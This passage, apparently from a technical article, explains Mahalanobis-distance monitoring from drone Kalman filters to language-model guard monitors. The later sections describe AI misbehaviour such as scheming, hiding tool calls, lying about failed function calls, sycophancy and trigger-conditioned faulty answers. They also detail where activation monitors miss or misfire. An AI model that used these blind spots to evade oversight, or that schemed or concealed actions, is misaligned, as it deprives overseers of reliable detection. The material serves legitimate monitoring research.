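max over i of |yᵢ| / (g sᵢ)

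which is the maximum-deviation form. PX4 rejects the measurement if the ratio is above 1, and in normal flight it should mostly stay below 0.5.

ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* also describes one ratio for each kind of measurement, with the same limit of 1, and gives values below 0.3 as typical for good sensors. It does not explain how the filter combines components, such as north, east and down velocity, into one ratio.

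A *joint gate* would instead compare D² = yᵀS⁻¹y with a chi-squared threshold. If a drone is flying north-east and the filter is unsure how far the drone has travelled, the north and east innovations might have a correlation of 0.9. A satellite position two standard deviations north and two west of the predicted position passes a gate of three standard deviations on each axis, but its D is 8.94, well above the joint 99 per cent threshold of 3.03.

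Checking components separately avoids inverting a matrix, which helps on a small computer. PX4 calculates in single precision and already has to correct its covariance matrix when numerical errors make it unusable.

When a false alarm makes an autopilot's filter reject a good measurement, the filter relies more heavily on its motion sensors, whose errors accumulate, so the next innovation may be even larger. After enough rejections, PX4 may reset its estimate to match the measurement, which helps if the estimate was wrong. The reset can be dangerous if the measurement itself is wrong. For example, in its default mode, PX4 can reset to a false satellite position when the operator turns satellite navigation on in mid-flight.

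A large innovation also does not show whether the measurement or the prediction is wrong. Strong vibration can disturb the motion sensors so badly that PX4 rejects readings from a working barometer. According to ArduPilot's documentation, bad motion data can produce large innovations for every other sensor. Both autopilots can run several filters on different motion sensors, and PX4 finds the best combination by comparing how consistent each filter is with its measurements.

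Another option is to reduce the influence of a suspicious measurement without discarding it. Fornasier and colleagues do this for satellite navigation by enlarging the innovation covariance, so the measurement changes the estimate less.

### Correlations that the filter does not expect

Even a joint gate can miss an error in the filter's model. Haydon and Brashar, in *A Monitor for Correlated Kalman Filter Innovations*, consider a receiver that measures its distance from two satellites. Atmospheric disturbances affect both measurements in the same way, but the filter models their errors as independent.

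They first whiten each innovation with the Cholesky factor of S. If the filter's model is correct, the whitened components are independent and have a variance of 1. Two standard monitors then check them:

- The *Snapshot* monitor checks the size of each component separately.
- The *Sequence* monitor adds up the squares of all the components over a series of measurements. For a single measurement, this sum is D², so the check is the same as a joint gate.

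Neither responds much to an unexpected correlation. If two components each have a variance of 1, their squares over 100 measurements add up to 200 on average, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.5. The worn coupling in the last section was easier to detect because D's covariance matrix contained a correlation that had weakened. Here the matrix contains no correlation, so D has no term involving both components.

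Haydon and Brashar's *Sphericity* monitor checks the covariance of the whitened innovations directly. Over L measurements with M components each, it calculates

−LM(1 − ln L) − L ln det B + tr B

where B is the sample covariance matrix multiplied by L, and tr B is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the model is correct and L is large, this score has a chi-squared distribution with M(M + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. For two components with a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the score simplifies to −L ln(1 − r²). With 100 measurements and a correlation of 0.5, it is about 28.8, well above the 99 per cent threshold of 11.3.

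The Sphericity monitor detected the problem in 99 per cent of 100,000 simulated trials with this correlation, while each of the standard monitors detected it in less than 2 per cent. The Sphericity and Sequence monitors used 100 samples per trial, and the Snapshot monitor used one.

Haydon and Brashar then simulated the satellite receiver 100 times, with one pair of measurements a second and a true correlation of 0.9. The Sphericity monitor raised an alarm within 26 seconds in every simulation, whereas the Sequence monitor was above its threshold in only about 6 per cent of them at any given time. The new monitor needs a series of measurements at least about five times as long as the number of components. With fewer than ten pairs, it sometimes raised false alarms even when the filter's model was correct.

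## Monitoring learned controllers and language models

A Kalman filter uses equations that an engineer wrote. Many newer robots, and all language models, instead use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. Engineers rarely know what each part of a network does, but a monitor can read the network's internal values and measure how far they are from those that occur in normal operation.

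### Activations as signals

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called *activations*. The box monitors described earlier read the activations of hidden layers. To compute D from activations, the engineer records them while the network runs on the reference inputs, then treats them like a drone's sensor readings.

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and produces a list of activations for each one, so the engineer must use one token's activations or combine those of several. The last token is a common choice because, in most current models, only its activations can depend on the whole text. A single layer may have thousands of activations per token, so the sample-size problems of large covariance matrices apply too.

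The method assumes that the network represents harmful and harmless inputs differently. If a harmful input and a harmless one produce the same activations, they have the same distance, however good the reference data are. This can easily happen, because training does not reward a network for preserving distinctions that do not affect its output. A network that counts cars in a picture might produce nearly the same activations whether or not one of the cars is on fire.

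### Distances to each category

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) made activation-based distances popular with *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. For an image classifier, they calculate a mean μ_c for each category c and one covariance matrix Σ for all categories, with each training example's deviation measured from its own category's mean. If f(x) is the list of activations for input x, the squared distance to category c is

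D_c² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the score is the smallest D_c² over all categories. The full method also combines scores from several layers, with weights fitted to a small set of normal and abnormal examples. That version therefore needs some examples of what it is supposed to detect.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed the *relative Mahalanobis distance* in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. It is meant for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data. The score is

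min over c of (D_c² − D₀²)

where D₀² is the squared distance calculated from the mean and covariance of all the training data, ignoring categories. Deviations that have nothing to do with the categories appear in both terms and mostly cancel.

Suppose a network has two activations, and its inputs fall into two equally common categories. The first activation has a mean of −3 in one category and +3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, so its overall variance is 10. The second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both categories.

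| Activations | Smallest D_c² | D₀² | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), the centre of a category | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the categories | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 4), unusual only in the second activation | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |

The relative score picks out the input between the categories, but it gives the third input the same score as a perfectly typical one. Ignoring the second activation in this way helps if it is mostly noise, but does harm if it contains the evidence that an input is atypical, as it did in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test on house numbers.

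### One distribution for each action

Some controllers learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. MDX, a monitor described by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapts the category method to such controllers by treating each action as a category:

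1. Run the trained controller, and record its activations together with the action it chooses.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the activations recorded for each action.
3. In a new situation, calculate the distance to each of these distributions and keep the smallest.
4. Raise an alarm if the squared distance is above a chi-squared threshold.

One variant uses robust estimates of the mean and covariance, and another uses conformal calibration to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested MDX on simple control problems, Atari games and simulated driving, under random noise, deliberate attacks and unfamiliar situations.

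A monitor that keeps only the smallest distance can miss a wrong action, as with the gripper that closes when commanded to open. If the controller accelerates in a situation typical of braking, the monitor raises no alarm. To detect the error, it would have to measure only the distance to the chosen action's distribution. The method also needs a limited list of actions, so an engineer would first have to divide a continuous steering angle into ranges.

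### Faults in a simulated lander

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. Their Mahalanobis detector uses recorded readings of the lander's motion, such as its position, speed and tilt, instead of the controller's activations. They fitted every detector to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine faults, with 20 flights per fault and up to 500 steps per flight. Five faults altered the recorded readings, for example by adding noise or a delay. The other four changed the flight itself, for example by jamming an engine command.

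The scores below are averages over the nine faults, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The last column shows the share of normal steps that each detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps.

| Detector | Score | Average steps until alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 87.4 | 272 | 38% |
| Statistics of a moving time window | 83.9 | 49 | 38% |
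| Density estimated from nearby readings | 73.0 | 163 | 61% |
| Disagreement between several prediction models | 72.0 | 132 | 64% |
| Error in reconstructing the reading (autoencoder) | 70.5 | 130 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9 | 109 | 74% |
| Divergence of similar flights | 53.9 | 262 | 74% |
| Cumulative sum | 49.5 | 146 | 81% |

The Mahalanobis distance came sixth by average score, but its scores varied widely between faults. It scored 98.1 when all the readings suddenly shifted and 88.9 when an engine command jammed, and was the fastest detector of both. Over the other seven faults, it averaged about 57. A delayed reading is a normal reading at the wrong time, so a detector that looks at one reading at a time is unlikely to detect it. The lander also passes through distinct phases of flight, and two of its eight signals are on-off contacts in the legs, so a single mean and covariance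 matrix probably describe its normal behaviour poorly.

Mittag and colleagues calculated the scores by comparing each faulty flight with a normal one at the same step. On flights without a fault, the Mahalanobis distance was larger in the last two-thirds than in the first third about 66 per cent of the time. If they had only compared readings from before and after a fault began, this drift would have counted as successful detection.

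The alarm times are harder to compare, because the detectors use different rules for setting thresholds. The next-state predictor had the best score but was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest error on any held-out normal step. The comparison also covers only one simulated machine and one trained controller.

### Failures on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "place the carrot in the bowl", and produces a robot's movements. The tests in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used the activations of three such models to detect runs in which the robot failed. The Mahalanobis score in these tests was

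D from successful runs − D from failed runs

so it required examples of failure as well as normal data.

One rival method compared activations with their nearest neighbours in successful and failed runs. Another, SAFE, was a classifier trained on the outcomes of whole runs. The paper's detector, Hide-and-Seek, also learns from outcomes, but training pushes its highest score in a failed run above its highest score in a successful one. It can therefore treat the early part of a failed run as normal, for example when the robot drops a carrot only at the end.

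The figures below are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of failures detected and the percentage of successes accepted, so guessing gives 50. The first figure in each cell is for tasks in the training data and the second is for new tasks.

| Model and setting | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SAFE (better version) | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 67.0 / 51.3 | 75.8 / 63.9 | 82.3 / 77.5 | 85.2 / 83.4 |
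| π0, simulation | 78.8 / 63.4 | 58.0 / 62.3 | 87.0 / 80.1 | 88.5 / 89.2 |
| π0.5, simulation | 63.7 / 61.1 | 53.5 / 70.4 | 78.8 / 64.1 | 85.6 / 71.3 |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 68.3 / 68.1 | 67.4 / 65.8 | 99.2 / 79.7 | 96.6 / 91.4 |
| π0.5, real arm with kitchen items | 77.9 / 63.0 | 69.3 / 64.4 | 78.4 / 87.8 | 96.8 / 97.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance did worse on new tasks in every row, and with OpenVLA it was barely better than guessing. A new task probably changes the activations whether or not the robot succeeds, and the thresholds came from successful runs on the old tasks. The simulation tests also used only 210 training runs each, which may be too few to estimate the covariance matrix well.

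The distance came first on one measure, accuracy after a penalty for late alarms on familiar tasks with π0, scoring 71.5 compared with 69.3 for Hide-and-Seek. But if an operator already has dozens of recorded failures, these results favour training a classifier on them.

### Deciding when to plan

An alarm can trigger an automatic response instead of calling a person. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, use the Mahalanobis distance to decide how much computing a simulated robot should do before it moves. They start with TD-MPC2, a controller that takes about 26 milliseconds at every step to evaluate hundreds of possible sequences of movements. They trained a small network to imitate this controller, and it takes only about 0.4 milliseconds per step. The network works well in familiar situations but recovers poorly from unfamiliar ones.

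At each step, the program calculates D² for the controller's *latent state*, the list of numbers its network uses to summarise the robot's situation. The reference data are latent states from the small network's earlier runs, and 0.01 is added to the diagonal of their covariance matrix. If D² is below the threshold, the small network chooses the movement; otherwise, the planner does.

The check takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so the time per step depends almost entirely on how often the planner runs. In one group of tests, it ran on 33 per cent of steps. The small network handled the rest, and reading the state, checking it and simulating the robot took another 1.9 milliseconds or so. The expected time is

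0.33 × 26.3 + 0.67 × 0.4 + 1.9 ≈ 10.8 milliseconds

which is close to the measured average of 10.9.

Goh and colleagues tested the method on 103 tasks in four collections. The next table shows the average total reward on the DMControl collection, which covers simulated walking and handling objects. The threshold is the 90th percentile of D² on held-out states. The disturbances include sensor noise, sudden pushes and changes in gravity.

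| Method | Normal reward | Time per step | Reward with disturbances | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner at every step | 820 | 27.3 ms | 616 | 27.2 ms |
| Small network only | 623 | 1.6 ms | 405 | 1.7 ms |
| Planner on half the steps, on a fixed schedule | 813 | 14.4 ms | 577 | 14.5 ms |
| Planner when D² is above the threshold | 785 | 6.5 ms | 586 | 13.6 ms |

A fixed schedule that used the planner on a fifth of the steps took about as long as the distance-based switch in normal runs but earned only 743. With the distance-based switch, disturbances raised the planner's share of steps from 18 to 45 per cent, although nobody told the program that conditions had changed. However, the difference between 586 and 577 is well within the margin of error.

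The distance was less useful on the other collections. On MyoSuite, which simulates muscles and joints, running the planner on a tenth of the steps succeeded in 40 per cent of runs and took 6.6 milliseconds per step. The distance-based switch succeeded in 37 per cent of runs. It took 22.6 milliseconds per step because it called the planner on 60 per cent of steps, although a 90th-percentile threshold should have called it on about 10 per cent. This may be because the planner moves the robot into states that the small network never visited, which then trigger more planning.

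Goh and colleagues also tried restricting the reference data to states where the small network earned at least as much reward as the planner did at the same point in a run. This brings "typical" closer to meaning "handled well". On MyoSuite, the best of these versions succeeded in 39 per cent of runs and took 15.7 milliseconds per step.

The alternative detector used the Tanimoto distance, which measures how much two vectors overlap. In normal runs, the reward did not differ significantly between the two detectors. In runs with disturbances, the reward was significantly higher with the Mahalanobis distance, but that detector also triggered the planner more often, so extra planning may explain part of the advantage.

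A false alarm here takes 26 milliseconds of computing and nobody has to investigate it, so a low threshold is acceptable, even one that half of all normal states exceed. All these tests were simulations, and the switch can react only after the robot has reached an unusual state.

### A small distance with a large error

Using a small distance as a reason to trust a prediction is more dangerous. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict the first 72 hours of a nuclear accident, as a fast substitute for the detailed physical simulation MAAP. The network predicts ten plant variables, such as pressures and water levels, in 15-minute steps, and each prediction becomes part of the input for the next.

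They decide which predictions to trust by calculating the Mahalanobis distance from the predicted variables to the training data at every step, then averaging it over the whole prediction. They accept the prediction if the average is below a threshold, and otherwise run MAAP. The threshold is the 40th percentile of the distances for 550 calibration scenarios.

This rule accepted about 37 per cent of another 550 scenarios. Jeong and colleagues count a prediction as failed if its squared error exceeds that of a flat line at each variable's true average. No accepted prediction failed for any of four separately trained networks. The distance ranked failures well, with a score of 89.5.

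They also applied a stricter engineering test to predictions of the temperature at the reactor core's exit. A prediction fails if its peak is wrong by more than 100 kelvin, if it passes 1,477 kelvin more than an hour too early or too late, or if only the prediction or only the reference simulation reaches that temperature. On average, 8.8 per cent of accepted predictions failed. The distance scored only 57.9 at ranking these errors, little better than guessing.

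As Jeong and colleagues point out, a small distance cannot rule out a large error. A wrong prediction can consist entirely of plant conditions that are common in the training data but belong to a different accident. Averaging can also hide a brief rise in distance. One network's threshold was 2.25. If D were 1.9 at 275 of the 279 predicted steps and 20 at the remaining four, which cover an hour, the average would be 2.16 and the rule would accept the prediction. Adding a limit on the largest distance would catch the brief rise, but not a prediction of the wrong accident made up of common conditions.

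### "Quirky" language models

The same two problems arise with language models, where the unusual behaviour may be a plausible wrong answer. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects.

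They fitted each detector to the model's activations on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether it could distinguish the two kinds of behaviour on hard questions with names not in the reference data. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding names generally lowered the Mahalanobis distance's scores, which suggests that it had partly been detecting unfamiliar names.

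With activations as signals, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 81.6 on Mistral and 74.1 on Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 84.6 and 76.2. No detector worked on every task and model. The next table shows the average score over all the detectors, with the best result in brackets:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 96 (98) | 97 (100) |
| Addition | 86 (100) | 93 (100) |
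| City populations | 91 (99) | 49 (58) |
| Sentiment | 49 (76) | 53 (74) |

The best results are optimistic because identifying the best detector requires the correct labels, which an operator watching for an unknown kind of misbehaviour does not have.

The choice of formula mattered less than the choice of signals. Across tasks and layers, scores from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector that estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. Johnston and colleagues also divided the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts by the total variance of the activations. No detector performed well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. This directly supports the assumption that the network has to represent the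 difference for detection to work. In preliminary tests, a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance did worse than the ordinary one.

### Seven kinds of unseen misbehaviour

Developers often add a *guard model* to a language model: a second model that reads a conversation and estimates whether it is unsafe. A guard model learns from labelled examples, so it may miss kinds of misbehaviour its developers did not foresee. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a distance can help detect what guard models miss.

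Existing guard models have already seen a huge range of unsafe conversations, which makes it hard to find a new kind for a test. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations, which deliberately left out seven kinds of misbehaviour:

- *Jailbreaks*: the user tricks the model into answering a harmful request.
- *Missing tools*: the model pretends that a software function exists or has worked. In one example, the user asks for a pizza and the model calls a mortgage calculator.
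- *Hidden tool calls*: the model does something such as sending private data to an outsider, and conceals it.
- *Insecure code*: the model writes code with security flaws.
- *Scheming*: the model recognises that it may be under evaluation and plans for a harmful result later.
- *Extreme sycophancy*: the model flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- *Controlling behaviour*: the model tries to direct the user's actions.

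Their benchmark is called MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. The Mahalanobis monitor reads the activations of the guard model's last layer at the last token, and its reference data are the safe training conversations. The combined score is

guard score + λ × D

where λ (lambda) is a weight. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not need examples of the seven unseen kinds. They then set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations.

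One rival to the distance was *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The table shows *recall*, the percentage of unsafe conversations that each monitor flagged, for guard models based on Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Kind of conversation | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
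| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 38.8 to 44.8 per cent. This average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already detected well. On the seven unseen kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3 to 38.1 per cent. The largest gain was on jailbreaks, where recall rose by 18 percentage points.

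No method in the study reached 20 per cent on insecure code or on either kind of function-call deception. All the function calls in the training data had succeeded and carried the label "safe", so the guard model may have learned that function calls are safe. Perplexity did not help because Feng and colleagues averaged it over the conversation, and only a few tokens in a deceptive function call are surprising.

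The number of signals may explain part of the distance's weakness. A layer of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations per token. For that many Gaussian signals, D would average about 60, which is within the study's typical range of 50 to 100. The 99 per cent threshold for D² would be about 200 above its average, so a change along a single direction would have to be about 14 standard deviations to raise an alarm half the time. Real activations are not Gaussian, but variation in thousands of other signals can clearly hide a small, specific difference.

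Recall also depended heavily on the choice of activations. When Feng and colleagues averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens, average recall was only 39.3 per cent, almost the same as without the distance. Last-token activations from a Gemma model without guard training gave 39.4 per cent. The guard model makes its decision from the last token, so training had shaped that token's activations to separate safe from unsafe conversations. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the test conversations, so the best one may look slightly better than it would on new data.

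The distance improved average recall for all six guard models they trained:

| Guard model based on | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0 | 43.6 |

The numbers in the model names are billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. With both the distance and perplexity, the smallest Qwen model reached 36.7 per cent, slightly more than the guard model 20 times its size. Five guard models together did no better than one, because their scores were highly correlated.

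Developers could instead train the guard model on more kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues tested this by training it on six of the seven kinds and measuring recall on the seventh. For a fair comparison, they also trained separate guard models with one extra kind each and counted a conversation as detected if any of these flagged it. With Gemma 2 2B, training on all six kinds together raised recall on scheming from the separate models' combined 36 per cent to 70 per cent. However, it lowered recall slightly on jailbreaks, from 46 to 44 per cent, and halved it on missing tools, from 17 to 8 per cent. Training on more kinds of misbehaviour therefore did not reliably help the guard model detect a new kind.

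### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

The Mahalanobis distance causes many false alarms when harmless conversations are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and ran the Gemma 2 9B monitors on them. The guard model flagged none on its own, 10.9 per cent when combined with perplexity, and 98.4 per cent when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. This last monitor flagged only 8.5 per cent of the conversations with hidden tool calls, so a change of language affected the distance far more than deception did.

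The 1 per cent false alarm rate applies only to conversations like those used to set the threshold. Suppose a service handles a million safe conversations a day, and 1 per cent of them are in a language missing from the reference data. The monitor would flag about 9,900 of the 990,000 familiar conversations and 9,840 of the 10,000 in the new language, roughly doubling the number of false alarms.

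Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check unfamiliar conversations and add the harmless ones to the reference data. After they added 20 Swahili conversations, the monitor flagged 7.6 per cent of the Swahili test set, and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8 per cent. The additions raise the estimated variance in the directions where Swahili differs from English, so later Swahili conversations get smaller distances. In the example, the 9,840 extra false alarms would fall to 760.

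This works well for a large, uniform change such as a new language, because the service would collect 20 examples within minutes. It works much less well for many small changes. If the same 10,000 daily conversations were split evenly among 1,000 kinds, the service would need two days to collect 20 examples of each, and staff would have to check 20,000 conversations. By then, users may have moved on to other topics and tools. Retraining the guard model also changes its activations, so the developer has to recalculate the mean and covariance matrix from all the stored examples.

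Adding harmless examples to the reference data can also make harmful ones harder to detect. Swahili examples make Swahili look normal, just as a fault in a drone's reference data makes that fault look normal. If developers added many harmless conversations with failed function calls, a conversation in which the model lies about a failed call might also look more typical. MOOD does not include unsafe conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged recall of 44.8 per cent does not show whether the monitor would still detect misbehaviour in Swahili after the harmless examples were added.
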